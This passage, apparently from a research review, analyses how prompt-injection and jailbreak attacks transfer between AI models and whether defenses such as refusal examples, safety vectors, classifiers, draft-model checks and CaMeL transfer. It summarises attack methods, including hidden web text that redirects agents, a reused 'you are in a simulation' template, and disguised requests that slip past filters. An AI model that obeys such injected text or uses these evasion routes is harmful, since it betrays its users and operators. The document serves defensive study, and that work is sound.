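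The way the organizers shared the data did little to help the weaker companies. No laboratory received the attacks on its rivals' closed models, so only Anthropic could study the 44 attacks on its Opus 4.5 model that transferred best. Those attacks would have made an excellent test set for the other companies.

### The same pattern in a fixed set of attacks

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models transfer well because they exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Another possible explanation is that these attacks are stronger overall. A model that stops 199 in 200 attempts is harder to beat than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so attacks that beat it will probably also succeed more often against other models.

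*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the effects because it used the same attacks on every model. It gave agents 18 ordinary tasks on copies of six websites, including Gmail and Amazon, from an existing test environment. It combined each task with 35 pieces of hidden text, for a total of 630 attacks. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to the attacker's site. This is an easier goal than making an agent take a specific harmful action and conceal it, as competitors usually had to do.

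Attack success rates ranged from 13% on GPT-5 to 43% on DeepSeek-R1. Attacks that beat GPT-5 transferred to the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1. This looks like the pattern from the competition, although nobody had designed any of the attacks specifically for GPT-5.

Of the 630 attacks, 80 succeeded against GPT-5, 273 against DeepSeek-R1, and about 71 against both. About 89% of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 transferred to DeepSeek-R1 (71 of 80), while about 26% transferred in the other direction (71 of 273). Both rates count the same 71 attacks, so they differ only because more attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1.

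GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 share some weaknesses. Of all the attacks, 43% worked on DeepSeek-R1, so if the two models' failures were independent, about 35 of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5 would also have worked on DeepSeek-R1. Twice that many did. Some of the overlap may come from the design of the pages, since 77 of those 80 attacks used a button and only three used a link.

An asymmetric transfer matrix therefore does not by itself show that robust models have a deeper kind of flaw. The competition provides some evidence that attacks on Opus 4.5 were unusually strong. They worked at least 44% of the time on every other model, including Gemini 3 Pro, against which only 16% of the full set of attacks worked. But this result fits either explanation, and the organizers' data cannot distinguish them.

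A low attack success rate can be misleading if the model is also bad at ordinary tasks. In TRAP, Llama 4 Maverick had a fairly low attack success rate of 17%, but even when it was not under attack, it completed only 22% of its tasks. It may sometimes have failed to follow the hidden instructions for the same reason it failed to follow the user's. GPT-5 resisted more attacks and completed 89% of its tasks.

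### Templates that work in many scenarios

Some competitors found a text that worked in one scenario and reused it with small changes in others. Dziemian and colleagues looked for these families of related attacks by measuring the similarity between successful attacks. The largest family had 63 attacks, all from one person, who told the agent that its surroundings were a simulation. Attacks in this family succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

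The template's 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models, so it is less universal than it may appear. The competitor also adapted the text to each scenario, so this is not strictly attack transfer. But changing a few words takes almost no effort, and the effort required of an attacker matters more here than the definition. The next four families were much smaller, with 6 to 19 members, and each worked in three to eight scenarios.

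Zou, Lin and colleagues had found a similar template in 2025, with a blank for whatever the attacker wanted done. It worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, both now obsolete. Competitors in a separate 2026 contest also won with attacks that were not specific to one kind of job. In Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the organizers describe how essentially the same trick got a false approval past an expense agent and made a supply agent order fifty times too much. A company that tests only its customer-service agent may therefore also learn about weaknesses in its other agents.

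Defenders gain little by blocking the best-known attack strategies one at a time. Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies, of which the most successful worked 4.3% of the time and the least successful 1.6%. Most attempts combined several strategies. The researchers conclude that developers need to limit what agents can do as well as train them to resist attacks.

Tailoring an attack to the user's task can still make it more likely to succeed. Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the wording in the hidden texts for two tasks, so that the texts mentioned what the user had asked for. The average attack success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. The samples were small, with 35 attacks per task on each of six models, and tailoring did not help against every model. Attackers can guess many tasks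 in advance, since people often ask agents to summarize a meeting or an email, and guessing takes much less work than researching a particular victim.

### Conditions that helped or hindered competitors

The 2026 competition probably overstates transfer, because competitors could find an attack on one model and then refine it on another. An attack that succeeded on Opus 4.5 may have been first found on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which case its success on Gemini is weak evidence of transfer. The top 50 competitors accounted for about 88% of all activity, so the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 may also reflect the habits of very few people. With only 44 attacks, each run once, a measured rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if the attacks were unrelated.

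Competitors also had an easier task than real attackers. They knew the conversation and the target action in advance, and they faced no filters because the organizers asked companies to switch off any they normally put around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the competition's success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The competition did not test attacks that involve exchanging several messages with an agent, as a real attacker might.

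The organizers also switched off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering, for ten of the 13 models. They wanted a fair comparison with models that cannot reason, but many customers leave reasoning on. The evidence that reasoning would have made a large difference is weak. Replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. In the 2025 competition, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reasoning on in 2026 and still had the highest attack success rate.

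Anthropic had a possible conflict of interest, since it proposed the 2026 competition and its models did best. However, Gray Swan ran the competition, and competitors did not know which models they were attacking. OpenAI, Meta and two government institutes also took part in the research. The number of people who attacked a model had no clear relation to how often it failed, so Opus 4.5 does not seem to have done well simply because few people attacked it.

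### How newer models have done

Gray Swan has continued to hold competitions and build new tests from the results. A version from the first half of 2026 contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose these attacks because they had transferred well between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results only for models that competition participants had not attacked. The test therefore measures how well these attacks transfer to new models.

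The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. The July figures come from an earlier version of the test. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) and *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* (The Decoder) reproduce them from Anthropic.

| Model | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not yet released | 1.0% |
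| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Best model from another company | 16.5% (Muse Spark) | 9.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

A single attack succeeded on Fable 5.1, the best-defended model, only 0.1% of the time, so it now resists almost every attack that people developed on other models. In September, attacks succeeded against most of the other companies' models between 24% and 53% of the time. The gap between companies has remained large, even though they have all had access to the published research.

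Attack success rates for Opus 5 and Fable 5 more than doubled between July and September. The newer test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks than the version Anthropic used before. Anthropic also changed the procedure so that a classifier passed some requests to an older Claude model. This change probably doesn't explain the increase, because attacks on Fable 5 succeeded slightly less often when the older model answered. The most likely cause is that the newer attacks are better, so a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks can go out of date within months.

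Repeated attempts help attackers less than they would if attempts were independent. In July, a single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20%. Successes apparently cluster in certain scenarios, so an attacker who has failed ten times is probably in a scenario where the model is hard to beat.

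Rankings of similar models depend heavily on the choice of attacks. On Gray Swan's test in July, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna was the least, with an attack success rate of 43.9% after 15 attempts. The order was reversed in OpenAI's tests, reported by TechRepublic, where the average attack success rate was 2.94% on Luna and 3.77% on Sol. These differences are small, but they do not support the idea that Luna is much weaker.

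Anthropic's results from an automated attacker are a stronger reason for caution. Gray Swan trained the attacker, Shade, against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario and no filter for prompt injections.

| Model, with reasoning on | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
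| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 had the best overall score on the replayed attacks, and in that test's coding scenarios attackers succeeded only 0.3% of the time when given 15 attempts. Against Shade, it was by far the weakest of the three. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on the replayed attacks in July, at 5.9% after 15 attempts, but much better against Shade. Shade had practiced on the same scenarios and on models from the same company, and either advantage could explain its success. Some attackers could realistically have these advantages, since coding agents do similar work for many customers and older models often remain on sale. Later in September, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the new model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection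 test the company had run.

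## Experiments that move a defense from one model to another

Researchers routinely test an attack on several models but rarely do the same with a defense. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) notes that most jailbreak defenses are designed and tested on a single model. It calls itself the first study of how one simple kind of defense transfers between models that behave more or less alike. Premise 2, that a defense developed for one model does not protect others, is therefore based more on the practice of testing defenses on one model than on evidence that they fail to transfer.

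One possible reason is that security researchers prefer to write about attacks. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. Security conferences and journals had about two attack papers for every defense paper, while general AI venues had nearly equal numbers of each.

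These counts depend heavily on the choice of reviews. One review, on attacking models whose internals are hidden, cited 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. Another, on defenses with mathematical guarantees, cited 162 defense papers and 19 attack papers. Zhang also concedes that a young field may need to learn how systems fail before it can protect them. Still, 518 defense papers is a large number, so a shortage of defense research cannot explain why so few people have tested transfer. Incentives may explain more of it, since each extra model tested in a defense paper is another chance for the defense to fail.

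Most earlier attempts reused material from other models to train a defense into a new one. In ensemble adversarial training, which Florian Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2017, a developer trains an image classifier on perturbations developed against several other models. In robust distillation, a new model learns to imitate one that has already had adversarial training. Both methods require a training run for every new model, so neither is defense transfer in the strict sense, although they may make the next defense easier to build. Protective prompts come closer, because a developer can tune one on a language model and paste it unchanged into another.

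### One refusal example on many models

Helm and colleagues tested a prompt of this kind as a defense. Before each user's request, the developer inserts one example of a harmful request and a refusal. The researchers collected 220 such examples, 20 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and took the refusals from five models on which attacks rarely succeeded. They took 100 of the refusals from Claude 3 Haiku because its refusals tend to include a reason.

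The researchers tuned the defense on 23 models. For each model, they tested all 220 examples against 99 attacks and kept the example that let the fewest attacks through. They then tested each winning example on 30 other models with 550 attacks. The full collection had 82 models from 24 companies, and the main results cover 51 that received defenses from at least three of the tuning models.

To measure how alike two models are, Helm and colleagues sent both the same prompts and used a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the two models' lists for prompt j, and there are m prompts, the distance between the models is

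D = √[(‖a₁ − b₁‖² + … + ‖aₘ − bₘ‖²) / m]

If the answers to two prompts are 3 and 4 units apart, D is √(25/2), or about 3.5. The method requires only a model's answers, so it works on closed commercial models too.

They counted successful attacks in two ways. The looser method, a keyword test, counted any answer of at least ten characters that contained none of 30 refusal phrases. The stricter method counted answers that GPT-4o-mini judged to give substantive help, and it found fewer than half as many successes.

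Defenses protected less as the distance between models grew. The rank correlation between distance and protection was −0.88 by the keyword count and −0.82 by the stricter one, where −1 would mean protection fell at every step. Both figures come from only ten group averages, which smooth out most of the variation between individual pairs of models, so the correlation across individual pairs is probably much weaker.

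A defense tuned on the model that behaves most like the one being defended cut the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 points for a defense tuned on another model from the same company. Under the stricter count, the advantage shrank from 4.1 points to 0.9. Similar behavior is therefore a slightly better guide to choosing a defense than a shared developer, which also predicted attack transfer poorly.

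Tuning made little difference. By the keyword count, an example tuned on a randomly chosen model, or on a model from the same company, did no better than one picked at random. It did slightly better by the stricter count. The next table gives the average fall in attack success rate, in percentage points, for the 15 target models that received every defense.

| How the developer chooses the example | Keyword count | Stricter count |
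|---|---|---|
| From the most similar of 23 tuning models | 27.6 | 15.0 |
| From the most similar of three tuning models | 25.8 | 14.9 |
| The same best example for every target | 28.2 | 15.0 |

Three tuning models were nearly as good as 23. But the last row suggests that a developer hardly needs to match defenses to models, since one well-chosen example did as well when used on all the models. Helm and colleagues identified that example in hindsight, though, and a developer would have to find it in advance. One reason one example worked so well may be that the models are not very diverse. When the researchers grouped all 82 by their answers, 67 fell into the same group.

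### What the refusal example costs

This result contradicts premise 2 for one defense, but that defense is poor. Helm and colleagues also sent the tuning models 100 harmless prompts. With the defense, the share that the models answered fell from 73% to 41% by the keyword count and from 68% to 47% by the stricter count. For attacks not used in the tuning, the extra refusals of harmless prompts roughly canceled out the extra refusals of harmful ones.

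Transferring a defense between models may therefore carry over little more than a general reluctance to answer. The harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in style, so ordinary users would probably have fewer harmless requests refused than these figures suggest. Transferred defenses blocked about as many harmless prompts whichever model they came from, so choosing a similar source model does not prevent these refusals.

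The experiment also did not test adaptive attacks, which have defeated many stronger defenses. It used attacks from an existing collection, none of which were designed to get past an inserted refusal. Each was the last message of an originally longer conversation. The target models, which range from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Flash, are also older than the current leading models.

The experiment took about 1.5 million queries and cost about $1,000. Tuning the defense for one model takes 220 × 99, or 21,780, queries, which would cost roughly $15 at the same average price. A company could easily afford that for every model it runs, so whether this defense transfers makes almost no difference to its budget. The larger loss is the useful work the defense blocks, which the company loses on every model. Transfer would save far more money with a defense such as adversarial training, but nobody can copy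 that into another model.

Helm and colleagues' map of similar models may be more useful for testing than for defense. Reusing a defense involves retesting, and a full test in their study takes 2,622 prompts. With only ten prompts, they could combine a new model's answers with its position on the map and identify the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.84 out of 1, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. Harmless prompts located a model on the map about as well as a typical set of harmful ones, so a company could get a first estimate of a model's vulnerability without sending it harmful prompts.

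They repeated the whole experiment on 100 versions of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, that differed only in their system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Although the weights were identical, the attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, so a safety test of the bare model gives little information about a particular product. A transferred defense beat a random example on 91% of the versions. Matching by similarity added just one percentage point, partly because they had selected the same example for 10 of the 21 tuning versions.

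Similarity between models also helps attackers, as Angell and colleagues found with jailbreaks. A developer whose model behaves like many others can reuse more of their defenses, but is probably exposed to more of the attacks on them. Defenders may be able to use this shared exposure to detect attacks. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether a jailbreak's effect on a small model can provide a warning before the prompt reaches a large one.

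### Copying safety training between related models

A developer with access to a model's weights can try to copy its safety training directly. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved parts of the weights from two models that had learned to refuse harmful requests into versions of the same models that had not. This restored refusals without any new training. Moving the layers that process each word on its own restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as moving the attention layers, which combine information from different words.

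*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) tests a lighter method that moves a single direction, a "safety vector" extracted from a model's internal representations. Using the vector strengthened the model's refusals. The paper also reports swapping vectors between 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of a model. Each version became safer with the other's vector, and general ability stayed about the same.

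Both experiments stayed within one family of models, and there is a geometric reason to expect worse transfer between families. A safety vector is a list of internal numbers, so it should have the same limit as the attacks on internal numbers that Gupta and colleagues tested, which mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models. A vector from one company's model might not even have the right number of entries for another's.

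Thousands of developers retrain the same few open-weight models, and this can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. If the original developer's safety training can be copied back in, these developers do not each have to rebuild it. The method helps careful operators and their users, but it does nothing against a person who downloads a model to misuse it.

### Image defenses that fail together

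Transferred defenses could also fail together. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests this for image systems, mainly with purifiers, which are programs that clean up a picture before it reaches a classifier. The simplest purifiers blur or compress the picture. Others redraw it slightly with a diffusion model, the kind of AI that generates images, to try to remove the attacker's changes.

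The researchers developed their attacks against one fast diffusion purifier, then tried them on eight others without first sending test pictures to those eight. They changed no color value by more than 4 steps out of 255, a quarter of the limit Nie and colleagues set in the attack on commercial models. For comparison, they ran an ordinary attack that targeted only the classifier behind the purifier. An attack succeeded if the system gave the picture any wrong label.

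| Target | Ordinary attack | Attack developed on another purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Two blurring filters | 31–33% | 94–96% |
| JPEG compression | 19% | 82% |
| Five diffusion purifiers | 5–25% | 58–91% |

The transferred attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, or 79.5% excluding a classifier with no purifier. Each attack took about 2.3 minutes of computing per picture. A company therefore gains little by keeping its purifier secret, because an attacker can develop the attack on a public one.

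The researchers used the same classifier with every purifier in this test to see whether changing only the purifier would stop an attack. Sharing a classifier makes transfer easier than it would be between two companies' products. Even so, attacks developed through a blurring filter succeeded only 7% to 16% of the time on four of the five diffusion purifiers, though about half the time on the fifth. As in the public competitions, attacks transferred more easily from strong defenses to weak ones than the other way.

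#### A stricter test of transfer

Researchers who measure transfer commonly allow changes of 16 steps and count any wrong answer as a success. Changes that large can spoil a picture enough to confuse many classifiers, even if the classifiers share no weakness. The study therefore limits changes to 4 steps and counts only pictures that every system labeled correctly before the attack. In separate tests, the attacker must produce one particular wrong label, which is hard to do by spoiling a picture at random.

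These rules greatly affect measured success rates. Against undefended classifiers, the best existing transfer attack succeeded 71.9% of the time under the common rules. It succeeded 14.3% of the time with the smaller limit, and 11.7% with the larger limit and a required label. Some published transfer rates for images may therefore be several times too high. The result from Nie and colleagues is less affected by this problem than most, because their attack used the larger limit but had to make each model identify the image as a particular scene.

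#### Why similar defenses share weaknesses

To explain the transfer, the researchers mapped which pixels could still affect each system's answer. For a classifier, they marked each color value +1 if raising it would increase the error, −1 if raising it would reduce the error, and 0 if changing it hardly mattered. They then compared the maps by cosine similarity. Maps from ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common, but those from adversarially trained classifiers overlapped even when the classifiers had different designs, and their sensitive pixels were mostly on the object in the picture.

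This makes sense as a side effect of a good defense. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore faint background patterns and rely on a bird's head and legs. Another classifier with the same training will also rely on them, so an attack that disturbs those features is more likely to work on both.

But overlapping maps do not always lead to much transfer. Among four adversarially trained classifiers, attacks transferred only 5.8% of the time on average. Among three adversarially trained versions of CLIP's image encoder, attacks developed on one succeeded against another 11.6% of the time. That is almost as often as attacks developed directly on the target (12.8%), but both kinds usually failed. The study's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, fits the purifiers much better than the adversarially trained models.

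### Well-defended models as tools for attackers

If defended models share weaknesses, an attacker should prefer to develop attacks on a defended one. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this in *Defense That Attacks* by adversarially training 36 image models and comparing them with ordinary versions of the same designs. They developed attacks on eight source models and tried them on 16 targets with 2,000 pictures. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the targets still labeled correctly, so a lower figure means a more effective attack.

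| Source model | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks generated on adversarially trained models did more damage to both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues conclude that a company that hardens its own model may make everyone else's models less safe.

The size of the effect is doubtful because the experiments allowed changes of 16 steps, a limit the later study considers too generous, against models trained to resist changes of only 2 steps. A defense's failure against changes eight times larger than it was built for is not very informative. The direction of the effect is better supported, since it matches the results from Fenaux and colleagues. With the limit at 4 steps, the shared-vulnerability study found an effect in the same direction, but a much smaller one. Simple attacks developed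 on an adversarially trained classifier beat the ordinary version of the same design 5.6% of the time, while attacks developed on the ordinary version beat the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time.

This also doesn't mean that companies should avoid adversarial training. An attacker needs a model's weights to develop these attacks, so a robust open-weight model helps them attack other models, but a robust closed model does not directly help. A university group trained all 36 models in this study, so a capable attacker could probably train a robust image classifier to practice on, and withholding one would only add that expense. Adversarial training is far more expensive for large language models, and nobody has shown that the same effect exists in them.

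### Whether diversity solves the problem

Defenders must therefore choose between repeating the same work at every company and sharing a defense along with its failures, as in a software monoculture. The obvious solution is to use defenses that differ enough to fail on different attacks. The shared-vulnerability study recommends this but does not test it, though its figures allow a rough test.

Suppose a provider picks one of the eight purifiers at random for each picture. The transferred attack then succeeds 79.5% of the time, the average across all eight. If the provider always uses the purifier that resisted best, the attack succeeds 58% of the time. Random choice is worse here because it sends most pictures through weaker purifiers that fail on the same attacks anyway. (An attacker who knew which purifier the provider had settled on might do better than 58%.)

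The four adversarially trained classifiers are a fairer test, because attacks transfer much less between them. The diagonal cells show how each attack performs on the model it was developed against.

| Source model | ResNet | ConvNeXt | ViT | Swin | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| ViT | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% | 14.1% |
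| Swin | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% | 13.8% |

If four companies each used a different one of these models, an attacker who developed attacks on only one model would do best with ViT, and those attacks would succeed 14.1% of the time on average across the four companies. If all four companies instead used identical copies of ConvNeXt, the strongest model, attacks developed on it would succeed 14.2% of the time, so diversity barely helps against this attacker. If the attacker can develop separate attacks for each model, diversity makes things worse, raising the average success rate from 14.2% to 30.2%.

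Diversity does help when the defenses are equally strong. Attacks developed directly on ResNet succeed against it about 32% of the time, and the same is true of Swin. If two companies both used Swin, they would face a 32% success rate. If one used Swin and the other ResNet, attacks developed on the attacker's best single source model would succeed 20% of the time on average. Diversity also helps across all four models when attacks can make changes of up to 16 steps. Attacks from the best single source then succeed 52% of the time, compared with 63% if everyone used ConvNeXt.

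So variety is worth having among defenses of similar strength, but a company that replaces a strong defense with a weaker, more unusual one will probably be worse off. Variety also brings back some of the work that sharing was meant to save, because somebody has to build several strong defenses instead of one. The figures come from four image classifiers and one simple attack, so they are more useful as an illustration of the trade-off than as a measurement of its size.

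There is even less evidence for language models. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defense that changes a model's internal representations to stop attacks developed on other models from working on it, which would be a way to make models deliberately diverse. In one test, the defense reduced the success rate of reused attack strings on a small model, Mistral-7B, from 51.3% to 1.8%. But that test reused the strings on different requests to the same model, so it measured universality rather than transfer between models. If many developers adopted this method, their models might also become alike in some new way, as happened with adversarial training.

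None of these experiments combined different kinds of defenses. The shared-vulnerability study compared purifiers with each other and adversarially trained models with each other, but didn't test attacks developed on one kind against the other. Two defenses that both try to make a model answer correctly will tend to be vulnerable at the same pixels. A filter outside the model, or a limit on what an agent may do, serves a different purpose and may have different weaknesses.

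## Tests of filters and system designs that do not depend on one model

Filters and permissions sit outside the AI model, so premise 2 (that a defense developed for one model does not protect others) should be false for them. One design could then serve all 200 systems in the cost model.

The work that remains depends more on the product than on the model. A school's homework helper and a chemical company's research assistant might run on the same model but need different rules about which chemistry to discuss. Someone also has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it, which tools each agent may use, and whom it may email without asking, and then test the finished product. In the cost model, fitting a shared filter costs $500 per system, but an agent with many tools could easily need more.

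### Filters trained from a written list

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a filter. The researchers start with a "constitution," a list in ordinary language of what the filter should permit and forbid. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes example requests and answers for each category. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then train two language models on the results, one to check each incoming request and another to check the answer as the main model writes it and cut it off if necessary.

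The permitted half of the list keeps the filter from blocking every mention of chemistry. To cover a new danger, the researchers edit the list and generate new examples.

Anthropic first tested a prototype of its filters by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then tested a more practical version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, and the success rate fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also increased computation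 by 23.7%.

Attackers did better against a public demonstration in February 2025. Over seven days, 339 people who each got an answer to at least one of eight questions spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. Attacking the demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week so that people could keep working on the same target.

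#### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could beat the 2025 filters by disguising requests and answers so that neither looked harmful on its own. The disguises also made the model less capable. Its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with another. The researchers replaced the separate filters with one that reads the request and the answer together, then looked for ways to run it less often.

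The final version starts with a probe, a simple formula that scores the main model's internal numbers as that model writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Serious breaks | Attempts | Added computing (2025 design = 100) | Real queries refused |
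|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters (2025 design) | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger filter if needed | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the added computing for the final version at about 1%, compared with 23.7% in 2025. The refusal rate was one query in 2,000 over a month of real traffic in December 2025. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on this version without finding a universal jailbreak.

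The savings are better established than the gain in strength. If the final version were only as strong as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the bounty program, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version that runs a small filter first. The researchers all work at Anthropic, but outside testers made the 198,000 attempts.

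These tests cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters would not stop a prompt injection that reschedules a meeting. Cybercrime is probably harder to filter, because attackers and defenders ask many of the same technical questions, so 0.05% is a poor guide to the figure for a filter that covers every kind of harm.

#### Which parts move to another model

In the tests above, Anthropic used separate classifiers built from Claude Haiku 3.5 to guard both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues treat those results as comparable because the system's robustness depends more on the classifier than on the model it guards. This is evidence that defenses can transfer between models, though only within one company.

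The probe does not transfer to other models because it reads the internal numbers of one particular model. Anthropic has to train a new probe for each model but can reuse the written list and the training examples. The researchers estimate that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 calculations per word fragment, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Access is the larger obstacle, because a company that rents a closed model cannot read its internal numbers and depends on the developer to add a probe.

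Because the probe reads those numbers, the impossibility result for filters does not apply to it. Its mistakes also tend to overlap less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' mistakes overlap with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier therefore avoids some of the correlated failure that weakens a pair of similar models.

### Attack transfer as a warning signal

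*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* describes a safeguard that detects attacks by relying on their transfer between models. It builds on Llama Guard 2, an existing filter that can check a prompt alone or with its answer. Checking the answer too gives the filter more information, but a large model's answer takes time and money to produce. The safeguard therefore has a very small model write 20 rough answers first. The filter checks each one, and if it flags four or more, the system blocks the prompt before the large model receives it.

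The small models had 125 to 135 million parameters, about 1/500 as many as the largest models they protected. A jailbreak written for a large model often makes a small one produce at least a few unsafe drafts, while harmless prompts almost never do. Four unsafe drafts out of 20 are enough to flag a prompt, so the filter can detect attacks that don't transfer reliably.

The draft check missed 32% fewer attacks on average than the same filter did when it read only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for nonsense strings of the kind Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, but only about 8% for AutoDAN, which writes readable jailbreaks. The draft check also missed 17% fewer attacks on average than the filter did when it read the large model's finished answer, although it did worse for some combinations of attack and model. It rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for a finished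 answer could take more than five minutes on the researchers' equipment.

The system wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless prompts, the same as the filter alone. That is 40 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final version, though the two figures come from different prompts. A public chatbot that blocked 2% of harmless prompts would probably lose customers.

The most interesting result for premise 2 is that the same small model and filter protected models from Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft without retraining. This is clearer evidence of defense transfer than Anthropic's, because the protected models come from different companies. However, all three models are now old.

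An attack that does not transfer to the small model produces harmless drafts, so the system forwards the prompt to the large model and never checks the large model's answer. The researchers argue that attackers would struggle to write such a prompt deliberately, because the two models divide text into different units. But earlier laboratory tests found many jailbreaks that failed to transfer even though nobody had designed them to. An attacker could test jailbreaks on their own copy of the small model and keep only those that fail on it.

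Even so, a jailbreak that works on many models is likely to trigger this filter, while one specific enough to avoid it may need new work for each target. In the cost model, that pushes the bulk attacker toward paying the full development cost every time.

### CaMeL, a plan that hidden instructions cannot change

CaMeL, introduced by researchers at Google DeepMind in 2025, is the best-studied system-level defense for agents. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

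1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email but never shows it to the planning model.
3. A quarantined model reads the email to find the address. It has no tools, and it can return only an email address.
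4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an email that anyone could have written.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address belongs to a trusted contact, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the assistant asks the user.

Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox. The inbox isn't forwarded, because the planning model never reads the instruction, the quarantined model cannot send mail, and the program has no forwarding step. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL's labels and policy check prevent this substitution, which Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the two models did not.

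The guarantee holds when the models change because the interpreter enforces it. If a company replaces both models, the interpreter will still run only the steps in the program and apply the same policy. The assistant will complete fewer tasks with a weaker planning model, but a hidden instruction still cannot add a step.

#### Tasks completed with and without protection

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that the original version of CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel jobs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this as comparable to an unprotected agent's performance, but later tests found a larger loss of performance.

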